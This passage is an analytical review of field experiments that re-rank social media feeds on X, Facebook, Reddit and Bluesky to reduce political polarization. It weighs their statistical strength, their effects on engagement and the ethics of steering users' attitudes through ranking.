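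In the Schwartz-based system, GPT-4o gives a 0 both to posts that have nothing to do with a value and to posts that contradict it. If Ana gives tolerance a weight of 1 and leaves every other value at 0, an attack on immigrants and a photograph of a cat get the same score. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues break ties by keeping X's original order, so the attack may well come first. To move the attack down, Ana would have to find another value it expresses and give that value a negative weight.

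Jia and colleagues came closer to measuring consequences, because their rules rate a post by the attitude it would promote in its readers. But the researchers and GPT-4 both predicted this effect from the text. The experiments showed that a whole feed ordered by these predictions reduced animosity compared with an engagement-ranked feed, but not that each post had the effect its rating implied. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice. A system that treats emotional language as a warning sign could therefore demote a justified protest along with a partisan insult.

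People would also adapt to this kind of ranking. If it favored caring posts, a company could add a sentence about loving its customers to every advertisement, which is much easier than treating them well. Publishers created the same problem for click-based rankings.

### Time and money

Alexandria takes five to ten seconds to reorder a feed of about 70 posts, and it repeats the process each time the user scrolls far enough to load more. This is too slow for a commercial feed, though Alexandria spends much of that time waiting for X to supply the posts.

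A platform could avoid most of the delay by rating each post once, at publication, and storing the result. The ratings do not depend on who is looking, and applying a user's weights takes only simple arithmetic. This would also cost much less. Suppose a rating costs a hundredth of a cent, users publish 100 million posts a day, and 50 million people each receive a feed chosen from 1,000 candidates (all invented figures). Rating every new post once would cost $10,000 a day, while rating every candidate separately for every person would cost $5 million.

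Even the personal adjustment that Epstein and colleagues developed would not require running the language model separately for each reader, because a much simpler model can apply it to the stored ratings. Another way to cut costs, suggested by Jia and colleagues, is to train a smaller model on a large model's ratings. The platform would then have to check the smaller model against human raters too, since it could add its own errors.

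Because the extension comes from an outside developer, it can reorder only the posts that X has already selected. It sends these posts to OpenAI for rating, which raises privacy concerns. It works only in a web browser because the mobile apps of large platforms generally do not allow this kind of modification.

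## Does changing a live feed change what people think and feel?

Milli and colleagues recorded how Twitter's ranking made readers feel at a single moment. To learn whether a ranking changes people over weeks or months, researchers have to alter some people's live feeds for that long and compare those people with others whose feeds stay the same.

### With the platform's help or without it

A platform can run experiments on a live feed more easily than anyone else. It can change the ranking for tens of thousands of randomly chosen users on all their devices, draw on every post it stores, and record what people do. But academics who work with a company can run only the experiments it agrees to, and platforms have recently become less cooperative.

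Researchers can change a live feed without the company's help if volunteers install a browser extension. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works on X. When someone opens X in a desktop browser, the page requests about 35 posts from X's servers. The extension intercepts the reply before the browser displays it and sends the posts to the researchers' server, which scores them and returns them in a new order. The page then displays them as if X had sent them in that order.

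In the team's own experiment, this added about three seconds when a participant first opened the feed. Later batches load in the background while people read, so further delays are hard to notice. Only 24 of 1,256 participants mentioned the wait. The server should also reorder the control group's posts, then discard the new order, so that both groups wait equally long.

Moving a post down is simple, because the extension already has the post and can hold it back until the reader has scrolled, say, 100 posts further. Moving posts up is harder, because the platform may have selected few of the posts that researchers want to promote. Researchers can write new posts, collect posts from chosen accounts or copy them from other participants' feeds. But an invented post needs working buttons, a chosen account may not write what the experiment needs, and a copied post may reveal something private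 or make little sense to people outside its original audience.

A browser extension can log likes, reposts and time spent. It can also insert a short survey between two posts, which measures feelings that may have faded by the time people answer a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. But if participants do half their reading in a mobile app, where the extension doesn't work, the experiment will probably understate the effect of changing the feed.

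The method also changes one person's feed at a time, so it cannot show what would happen if everyone in a network saw fewer insults and began to write differently. The platform's algorithm also keeps learning during the experiment. Participants who see fewer angry posts will like fewer of them, and X may then select fewer. The researchers will struggle to separate the effect of their own change from the effect of X's adjustment.

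### Replacing the whole ranking

The best-known experiments with a platform's cooperation took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. In a second three-month experiment, with about 23,000 other Facebook users, the researchers removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with a similar number of people and showed some of them about a third less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics.

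All three changes altered what people saw. The chronological feed contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook it had less uncivil language. People whose feeds had no reshares saw much less political news and knew less about current events. None of the changes had a detectable effect on affective polarization.

Small samples do not explain these null results. On a feeling thermometer, survey respondents rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100. If their answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, then by the rule of thumb for sample sizes, about 1,600 people in each group is enough to detect a 2-point shift. These experiments had several times as many.

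In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues questioned what the researchers had compared the chronological feed with. Facebook had temporarily changed its ranking after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and they showed that these emergency measures had reduced misinformation in the control group's feeds. Readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

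The criticism is strongest against its target, the finding about untrustworthy sources. Its consequences for the finding on polarization are less clear. Random assignment still made the comparison fair for those months, but one group saw a ranking that Facebook had made unusually cautious for part of that time. The usual ranking might have polarized people more, in which case the experiment would have missed some of its effect, but Bagchi and colleagues did not show that it would have.

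Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. The Meta experiment with chronological feeds switched the algorithm off for people who had already used it for years. If the algorithm had changed them early on and the change lasted, switching it off would not reveal that change.

To test this, Gauthier and colleagues needed people who were not yet using an algorithm. X lets users choose between a "For you" tab, which its algorithm ranks, and a "Following" tab, which in 2023 was chronological. They recruited Americans who used X; 76% were on the algorithmic feed and 24% on the chronological one. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. The table compares, in percentage points, people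 who had to switch feeds with those who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Switched to the algorithmic feed | Switched to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 (not significant) |
| Prioritises issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
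| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |

Switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions in a conservative direction, and switching it off did not move them back. To see why, the researchers used an extension that captured the first 100 posts a person would see in each feed. The algorithmic feed contained 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed, but only 3% more liberal ones. It also had 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations.

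People who moved to the algorithmic feed also began to follow conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds, which they were not using, contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. If they had switched the algorithm off at that point, they would still have seen much of what it had introduced them to, because they still followed those accounts.

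The explanation is plausible, but the roughly 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older, whiter and better educated than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to resemble each other and got similar results. They acknowledge that an unrecorded trait, such as a desire for control, could still explain why one group reacted and the other did not. The effects also seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. The effects are specific to X in 2023, whose algorithm favoured one political side.

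Gauthier and colleagues suggest that lasting follows help explain the Meta results. That may be right for political opinions in general, but it does not explain the results on affective polarization well. In this experiment, switching the algorithm on had no detectable effect on that measure either, so there was no change for the new follows to preserve.

### Moving only the hostile posts

Switching people to a chronological feed changes many aspects of what they see at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed one aspect, people's exposure to posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes. *Science* published the experiment in 2025 under another title.

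Their system first picked out political posts, broadly defined to include social issues and current events. A language model then checked each one for the eight attitudes that Jia and colleagues had used on their mock feeds, such as partisan animosity and support for partisan violence. The system flagged any post that expressed at least four. During the first three days, when the feeds were unchanged, about a third of the political posts people saw met this threshold, and these posts made up 10.6% of everything in their feeds.

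In July and August 2024, the researchers recruited American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. They excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political, about a quarter of those they screened. The 1,256 people who completed the study each took part in one of two parallel experiments, which had separate control groups. Both experiments lasted ten days, and the researchers altered feeds only in the last seven.

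In the first experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved all flagged posts far down the feed. The treated group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the second experiment, with 529 people, the extension added about one flagged post for every 30 posts. The added posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the participant's own politics. This raised exposure to flagged posts by 23%.

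The extension also placed occasional one-question surveys in the feed, and participants rated their feelings about the other party again the day after the experiment ended. The table shows the differences from each control group on scales from 0 to 100, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Flagged posts moved down | Flagged posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
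| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

The interval around each result for the day after barely excludes zero, so each result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Participants probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because about three quarters said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their use of X, and the rest guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly.

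Piccardi and colleagues equate the two shifts with 3 and 3.6 years of the long-term rise in American affective polarization. This comparison shows how large the shifts were, not how long they lasted, and nobody checked whether participants still felt warmer a month later. The effects on anger and sadness were no longer present in the final survey, which asked how often people had felt these emotions on social media in the past week. Feelings of calm and excitement did not change at any point.

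Oddly, a 23% increase in exposure had about as large an estimated effect as a 91% decrease, but the intervals are so wide that the true effects may differ in size. If they are similar, perhaps posts that attack the other party on the reader's behalf affect readers more than a typical flagged post does.

Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team was concerned about censorship, so it did not remove any posts. Participants could still find the downranked posts if they scrolled far enough. But cutting exposure by 91% is close to removal in practice, and the difference may not reassure critics of moderation.

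### Did people use X less?

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on the number of visits, time spent, likes, reposts or replies, and they suggest that any real effect would be small. Their figures make that less certain. When flagged posts were moved down, people reposted 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. When flagged posts were added, people reposted 1.07%, compared with 0.52%, and liked 5.46%, compared with 4.48%.

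All four differences are in the direction one would expect if hostile posts attract engagement. They may be due to chance, but a company whose reposts fell by more than a third would want to know whether the fall was real. The researchers chose their sample sizes to detect changes in feelings about the other party, not in reposting. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who hid toxic posts for six weeks, did find a small drop in engagement.

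Gauthier and colleagues' results also suggest that companies could lose engagement by changing their feeds. Switching on X's algorithm raised a combined index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, and posts in the algorithmic feed had on average almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. However, the study compared whole feeds, and the algorithm also showed 21% more posts from entertainment accounts. A platform could keep those posts while moving hostile ones down.

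### What people believe about everyone else

A feed may also change what people think others feel. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues tested this on Bluesky, where anyone can build a feed for other people to use, so they didn't need the company's help or have to guess how its algorithm worked. According to Northwestern University, they recruited 2,000 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each person to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was chronological, and the third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the reach of the small number of people who post most often and most extremely.

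The engagement-based feed amplified moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a separate figure of 57.3% for political posts after the election. People with the engagement-based feed came to believe that their network was more hostile to the other party than it was, but they did not post, like or share differently. Brady concludes that over two months this kind of ranking affects what people see more reliably than what they do.

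People with the engagement-based feed also misjudged what others thought of toxic posts, but the university's two accounts differ on the direction of the error. In one, Brady says that users underestimated how inappropriate others found these posts. Kellogg Insight reports the opposite, that users thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was. Both accounts call the result unexpected, which fits the second version better. That version also fits Brady's explanation that toxic posts often attract angry replies, which may lead readers to conclude that most people disapprove.

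The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based one, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. It is less clear why it worked. According to Kellogg Insight, the researchers made no judgement about content and only made the loudest accounts less prominent. According to Northwestern's other account, they designed the feed to make toxic posts less likely and constructive dialogue more likely. If that describes the ranking formula and not just the intended result, some of the improvement could come from rating content directly.

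Neither account gives a result for participants' own feelings about the other party. Someone can learn that opponents are less hostile than they seemed without coming to like them more, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more representative feed reduces affective polarization. Bluesky's users also lean left, which limits what we can infer about Republicans.

Jason Burton of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues studied beliefs about the world instead. Their paper, *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, describes a two-stage online experiment. The experiment did not take place on a live platform, though it sometimes appears alongside the field experiments. In the first stage, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, upvoted, downvoted or ignored 72 short posts on six topics, such as religion and the regulation of social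 media. In the second, 1,000 other people stated their beliefs on these topics, read feeds of just three posts, and stated their beliefs again.

The researchers chose the three posts at random, by total votes, by approval from the reader's own political side, by approval from both liberals and conservatives (bridging), or by how much they expected a post to improve the accuracy of the group's judgements. Posts approved by the reader's own side left people more polarised and less accurate than posts chosen any other way. Bridging increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases, and selecting for accuracy improved factual judgements compared with random and engagement-based selection.

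Showing people three posts and questioning them immediately reveals little about the effects of months of ordinary scrolling. But the experiment could measure accuracy cleanly because everyone answered the same questions. Participants also rated the posts from the most misleading selection as more "insightful", so a platform that ranked posts by how insightful users said they were might have chosen the feed that misinformed them most.

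### Why do the results differ?

Of these experiments on live feeds, only Piccardi and colleagues' detected a change in people's own feelings about the other party. It was also the shortest, and part of the explanation may be that the effect wears off before a three-month study ends. But such effects do not always disappear with time, since Stray and colleagues found a small reduction in affective polarization in their six-month trial on three platforms.

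The platform could also matter. Politics makes up a tiny share of Facebook posts, but it made up 32% of the feeds that Piccardi and colleagues altered. Reranking political posts changes little in a feed that has few of them. Yet Gauthier and colleagues also worked on X, with regular users, and found no effect on affective polarization.

Those two experiments on X differed most in what the researchers changed. Switching between a chronological and an algorithmic feed replaces many kinds of posts at once, and their effects may cancel out. On X, the algorithm showed more posts from activists but also more entertainment. On Facebook, the chronological feed showed less incivility but more politics. Piccardi and colleagues removed from view almost all of the posts they suspected of causing hostility and left the rest of the feed largely alone. This changed less of the feed than switching feeds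 does, but it changed exposure to the suspected posts far more.

Some attitudes also seem easier to change than others. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people's attachment to a party and their feelings about its rivals are too settled to change much in a few weeks, while opinions about a new war or a criminal investigation are still forming. This would explain why people in their experiment who came to see the Trump investigations differently did not become more Republican, but it does not explain why participants in the other experiment on X warmed to their opponents within a week.

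The content of the posts is therefore the most convincing explanation, but it remains a guess because the experiments differ in so many ways. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, chronological order worked almost as well as moving anti-democratic posts down. But their mock feeds were already all political, so chronological order could not make them more political, the way it did on Facebook. Comparing the two methods on people's own feeds, on one platform in the same weeks, would show whether the hostile posts are what matters.

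## What did the Prosocial Ranking Challenge find?

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge compared five new rankings, none of them chronological, on people's own feeds during the same election season. Prosocial ranking is meant to improve relations between people or the information they have, as well as to hold their attention. Stray and colleagues announced the competition in January 2024 with $60,000 in prizes. Anyone could submit a working ranking algorithm, and the researchers would test the best entries on volunteers who used Facebook, Reddit and X. Recruiting and paying enough people to test one algorithm cost about $50,000, so they planned to test at most five.

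The Prosocial Ranking Challenge received 21 entries, and its judges picked eight finalists. One finalist wanted to discourage people from scrolling further when the feed ran out of good posts. Another planned to demote posts with few likes per repost, which the team treated as one sign of divisive content. The judges looked for a plausible theory, a desirable aim and software that ran fast enough. According to the challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a ranker also had to avoid making people want to leave the experiment, because unequal dropout would bias the comparison. This rule was sensible, but it favoured changes that users would tolerate.

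Three of the five rankers in the trial came from the competition. The researchers chose the other two themselves because they were simple and only reordered existing posts. Both used the Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for qualities such as toxicity. Jigsaw helped pay to test these two rankers, and two of its employees co-wrote the paper, though the paper declares no competing interests.

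### Two kinds of bridging

Three of the rankers promote "bridging" content, which has two meanings. In the first sense, a post is bridging if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. X uses this principle to decide which Community Notes (corrections written by users) to show beneath posts. Suppose supporters of two parties rate posts from 1 to 5. One post gets a 5 from one party and a 1 from the other, while a second gets a 3 from both. Both posts average 3, but a system that ranks posts by the lower of their two ratings puts the second post first.

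Finalists from CNetS, a research centre at Indiana University, proposed judging posts by the political range of the people who responded and the emotions in their responses. The trial instead tested a ranker called Diverse Approval, which used the language model GPT-4o-mini to estimate how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post needed an estimated score of at least 3 from both. The researchers did not systematically check these estimates against the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats.

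The second idea is to look for qualities in the text that might ease division, regardless of who approves of the text. Jigsaw used people's ratings of 11,973 online comments to train classifiers to recognise such qualities. The Uprank Bridging ranker sorts posts by their average score for six of them: reasoning, personal stories, affinity (a sense of shared interests or outlook), compassion, respect and curiosity. The researchers dropped a seventh, nuance, after finding that its classifier mostly responded to comment length.

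The ranker called Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also subtracts points for negative qualities:

score = B − ½P − ½T

B is the average of the six positive scores. P is the average of the manipulative persuasion scores, which are for fearmongering, stereotyping, and a combination of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. T is the average of the scores for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity.

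The subtraction can change which item ranks first. Suppose the accusation against the mayor includes a moving story about a pensioner stranded at a bus stop. The accusation scores 0.40 for B, 0.50 for P and 0.30 for T, while the plainer bus guide scores 0.30, 0.02 and 0.02. Uprank Bridging ranks the accusation first. With the subtraction, the accusation's score falls to 0 and the guide ranks first with 0.28.

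| Ranker | What it did to the feed | Start in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Reordered posts and comments by positive qualities | 6 September |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Reordered posts and comments by positive and negative qualities | 6 September |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones predicted to appeal to both parties, and added more if they made up less than 15% of the feed | 5 October (Facebook 21 October) |
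| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political 20% of posts with ideologically surprising ones, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California | 6 October (Facebook 21 October) |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed | 5 October (Facebook 21 October) |

### How the trial worked

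Stray and colleagues screened more than 250,000 people, mostly through market research firms, to find Americans who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer. Of these, 17,095 installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove and add posts. The final sample was the 9,386 people who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of the five rankers or to a control group that kept the platforms' own order. The control group was about twice as large as each of the others. The extension delayed everyone's feed equally.

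The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025, but no participant had a new ranking for all six months. The first two rankers had been running for about four months when the final survey began on 10 January. The other three had run for about three months on X and Reddit, and for less than twelve weeks on Facebook.

The main analysis compared changes over time in the treated and control groups, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, people in both groups might start out 40 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other. If this gap grows by January to 43 points in the control group and 41.5 in the treated group, the estimated effect is a reduction of 1.5 points, even though both groups have become more polarized. Comparing people with their own earlier answers also removes stable differences between them, which helps to detect small effects. The researchers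 had planned for about 1,500 people per ranker, enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, but the effects they found were much smaller.

### Small effects in both directions

The researchers preregistered an analysis that pooled all five rankers. The table gives the pooled results and those for each ranker, and asterisks mark results that are significant at the 5% level. The first two columns are in standard deviations and the others are in minutes a day. The polarization index combines feeling thermometers with questions about having friends from each party. The experience index uses questions from the Neely Social Media Index, and a negative number means people reported worse experiences.

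| Ranker | Polarization | Experience | Facebook | Reddit | X | All three platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* | −0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* | −0.30* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* | +0.06 |
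| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 | −0.03 |
| Pooled | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* | −0.19 |

Polarization fell slightly relative to the control group, and people's experiences became slightly worse. The trial found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much the other party supports it. The 95% confidence interval for well-being runs from about −0.04 to +0.03 standard deviations, so the rankers probably didn't make people much happier or unhappier.

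Stray and colleagues also report that social trust rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The answer scale ran from 0, "Most people can be trusted", to 100, "You can't be too careful", so a higher raw score means less trust. They presumably reversed the scale before the analysis, but they do not say so, and without the reversal the result would be a fall in trust.

Two rankers, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", each significantly reduced polarization. "Uprank Bridging" alone had a smaller effect that was not significant. But the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* acknowledges that the trial was too small to detect differences between the rankers, so these results don't show that promoting constructive posts works only if the ranker also demotes hostile ones. Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility* lists the approach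 behind "Uprank Bridging" in a library of design ideas and rates the evidence "Emergent", which seems generous given that ranker's result.

The results also give little support to the theories behind the individual rankers. Add News was meant to make people better informed, but it had no significant effect on their knowledge of the news, although a test of five headlines is a crude measure. Challenging Stereotypes was meant to correct exaggerated beliefs about opponents, but its users' estimates of the other party's support for violence rose slightly, if they changed at all. Both rankers made people's experiences worse, perhaps because news can be depressing or because people disliked posts that contradicted their views. The team also could not properly test the rankers on users before the trial.

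Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect on polarization, but this is weak evidence against bridging by approval because the trial predicted approval with a language model instead of measuring it. The successful "bridging" ranker scored the wording of posts and took no account of who approved of them, although Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* calls the trial another success for the method behind Community Notes.

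### How firm is the result on polarization?

The study's public registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), lists ten primary outcomes. If the rankers had no effect on anything, ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one "significant" result 40% of the time. The paper mentions no correction for this. Its standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.02 for polarization, but a strict correction for ten tests would require 0.005 or lower. The result on people's experiences, with a p-value of about 0.002, would pass. The evidence that the rankers made social media slightly less pleasant is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization.

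A strict correction may be too conservative for the polarization result, though. Four of the five rankers were designed to reduce polarization, and all five estimates are in the same direction, although they share a control group and so aren't independent. Piccardi and colleagues had also reduced hostility towards the other party by altering feeds on X. A small real effect seems more likely than chance, but that judgment depends partly on the earlier work.

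Many participants dropped out. The first survey had 16,823 responses, the one before the election had 5,700, and the last had 3,739. Most of the early losses came from people who removed the extension within a week of installing it. Their departure can't have biased the comparison, because every feed stayed unchanged for at least two weeks. After that, people in the treated and control groups completed surveys at similar rates. The result should therefore hold for people like those who stayed, but people who leave such a study might react differently to a new feed.

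Democrats and people who leaned Democratic made up 62% of the sample. This imbalance seems to matter little for polarization, because the estimated effect was −0.026 in that group and −0.032 among everyone else. It is less clear whether the effect depends on using X. Among people who had not used X in the weeks before the change, the estimate was −0.015 and not significant. That would fit the earlier experiments, in which altering Facebook feeds did not reduce polarization. But when the researchers added people who used X for up to five minutes a week, the estimate returned to −0.027, and such light use can hardly explain the whole difference.

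### Where the two and a half years come from

On the feeling thermometers, the rankers narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties by 1.48 points, from an average of about 40. American affective polarization has risen by about 0.6 points a year over the last four decades, so Stray and colleagues conclude that the reduction equals about two and a half years of average increase.

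The division is correct, but its result is less certain than it looks. The thermometer result on its own is not significant at the 5% level. Its 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 3.0 points to an increase of less than 0.1 points, or from five years' worth of growth to none. The researchers also did not survey people again after removing the extension, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

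The comparison also leaves out how the gap narrowed. Participants became a little warmer towards the other party and a little cooler towards their own, by about the same amount, and neither change was statistically significant on its own. Someone who wants people to feel warmer towards the other party may not care about the second change.

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the Piccardi experiment measured only warmth towards the other party. If about half of the 1.5 points came from people feeling less warmth towards their own party, the comparable figure would be less than one point.

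### Did engagement fall?

The paper's title claims less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". The registered main measure of engagement was total active time across the three platforms, with separate platforms as a secondary analysis. On the main measure, people spent 0.19 fewer minutes a day, about 2% of the 8.5-minute average. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.40 minutes to a gain of 0.03, so the true effect could be zero or a loss of almost 5%. (The changes on the three platforms add up to −0.24 minutes, and the paper does not explain the difference.) The registration also included an engagement rate (likes and other actions divided by posts seen), but a software fault made it impossible to calculate. The number of these actions rose slightly, though not significantly.

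Time on Facebook fell by roughly 7% and time on Reddit by 11%, while time on X rose by 11%. The total across platforms does little to reassure a company that owns only one of them, since Meta, for example, would gain nothing from people spending longer on X. Stafford similarly objects that engagement fell on two of the three platforms despite the headline result. The fall on Facebook resembles the 9% drop that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured when they hid toxic posts there.

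The rise on X shows that its own ranking did not maximise the time these people spent there. The team says it doesn't know why time rose. Stafford speculates that X had made its feed so infuriating that people found the alternatives a respite. That might explain the results for four of the rankers, but Diverse Approval also aimed for less divisive politics, and it cut time on X by half a minute a day.

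The paper presents the pooled figures as averages across five rankers, but they are almost identical to its separate results for the two rankers that used Perspective. This is probably because the statistical model compares people only with others who have the same start date, and gives most of the control group a date in September. Most people whose rankers started in October would then have nobody to be compared with. The separate analyses of each ranker avoid this problem. A simple average of their results gives a loss of 0.29 minutes on Facebook, a loss of 0.12 on Reddit and a gain of only 0.13 on X.

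The effect on total time may also differ by party. Time hardly changed among Democrats, but among everyone else, mostly Republicans, it fell by 0.69 minutes a day, or about 8% of the overall average. The difference between the two groups falls just short of statistical significance, so it may be chance. If it is real, a platform with a larger share of Republicans than this sample would lose more time than the average suggests.

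The trial provides evidence that a platform can reduce polarization without losing much use. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranker lowered polarization and left total time almost unchanged. But the competition had favoured rankers that people would tolerate, so this result provides little evidence about the effects of stronger changes.

### Would a full rollout do more?

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone. One reason they give is that the extension could not change mobile apps, where most people use social media. About half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded an average of only about 8.5 minutes on the three platforms. Even if people overestimate their use and spend some of that time on other platforms, the rankers reached only a small part of what participants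 saw on social media.

They also expect people who become less polarized to share less polarizing material, which would improve their friends' feeds. Journalists and politicians might write more constructively if that won them a larger audience. This is plausible, since Facebook's 2018 change suggests that parties adapt to a ranking. But a campaign that knows the formula could instead add a personal story and some respectful phrases to an attack on its opponent, and the trial cannot show which response would be more common.

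In its announcement, the team goes further and describes the effects of an algorithmic change as "permanent, and potentially compounding". The trial can't establish either claim. Industry experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, and three of the five rankers had been running for only about that long by the final survey. The platforms have also changed their own rankings since then. X altered how it weighs replies in 2026, so a new trial there would have a different control feed.

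Several team members are now working on GreenEarth, open-source software that would let users of Bluesky and related apps choose prosocial feeds. The project could show whether people want such feeds and keep using them. But people who choose a feed differ from people who receive it by default, so the project would not show what happens when a platform changes everyone's ranking.

The paper has been available as a preprint since March 2026. No peer-reviewed version seems to have appeared, and Stray still referred listeners to the preprint in a seminar that July, *The Results of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. The team expects to write at least two more papers and to release anonymised data. It hasn't yet analysed the text of the 196 million posts and comments that participants saw, so it can't say how much less hostility the rankers showed them. Researchers can repeat the trial with the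 same classifiers only until 31 December 2026, the last day of the Perspective API according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

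## Is it legitimate to rank posts so as to change people's attitudes?

Four of the five rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge were designed to make people less hostile to their political opponents, and the fifth to make people better informed. The participants had agreed to join an experiment, though they did not know which ranking they would get. If a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone, most users would not have agreed to it.

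Suppose a woman opens Facebook to see photographs of her niece's wedding. She despises one of the political parties, for what she believes are good reasons, and the company ranks her feed to make her despise it less. Unlike a newspaper editorial, the feed gives her no argument to examine and reject, and she may never notice the change. Even if she ends up calmer and better informed, somebody else chose that end for her. She could object that this is paternalistic, because the company overrides her judgement for her own good or society's, and manipulative, because it changes her attitudes without engaging her judgement at all. The company could presumably also use ranking to make her dislike a party more. Tech Policy Press' *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?* calls Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X a breakthrough because it gives clear evidence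 that ranking alters political attitudes, but the same evidence is alarming to someone worried about manipulation.

Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, adds a political objection in response to Aviv Ovadya's proposal that recommenders favour bridging content. Clyde fears that a system optimised for bridging would reduce polarization by softening or silencing dissent. He asks whether climate campaigners should tone down bad news. He contrasts such a system with mini-publics, which are gatherings similar to citizens' assemblies. Mini-publics also tend to reduce polarization, but they do so through discussion, which a feed would skip, and participants leave with opinions they can endorse on reflection.

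### No ranking is neutral

In *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?* (Hendrix, 2021), the interviewer suggested to Stray that critics would accuse him of wanting an "algorithmic nanny state". Stray agreed that liberty matters but said that people also want a working democracy, so the two need balancing. He also argued that no ranking is neutral: "What you don't specify is left up to chance." The experiments support him. Twitter's engagement-based ranking worsened readers' views of their opponents, and switching on X's algorithm changed some political opinions. Chronological order has effects too, such as more political posts on Facebook, so a company still influences polarization if it refuses to consider it.

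This is a good answer to anyone who wants a feed to leave attitudes untouched, but it does not show that a company may pursue any influence it likes. Any choice of history books affects pupils' politics, but that does not entitle a school to choose the books that will win votes for one party. If some influence is unavoidable, the company has a reason to examine its effects and avoid bad ones, but it needs a further reason to target a particular attitude. Stray compares influence through a feed with education and public health, but schools and health agencies usually answer to elected authorities, while a ranking team answers to its employer.

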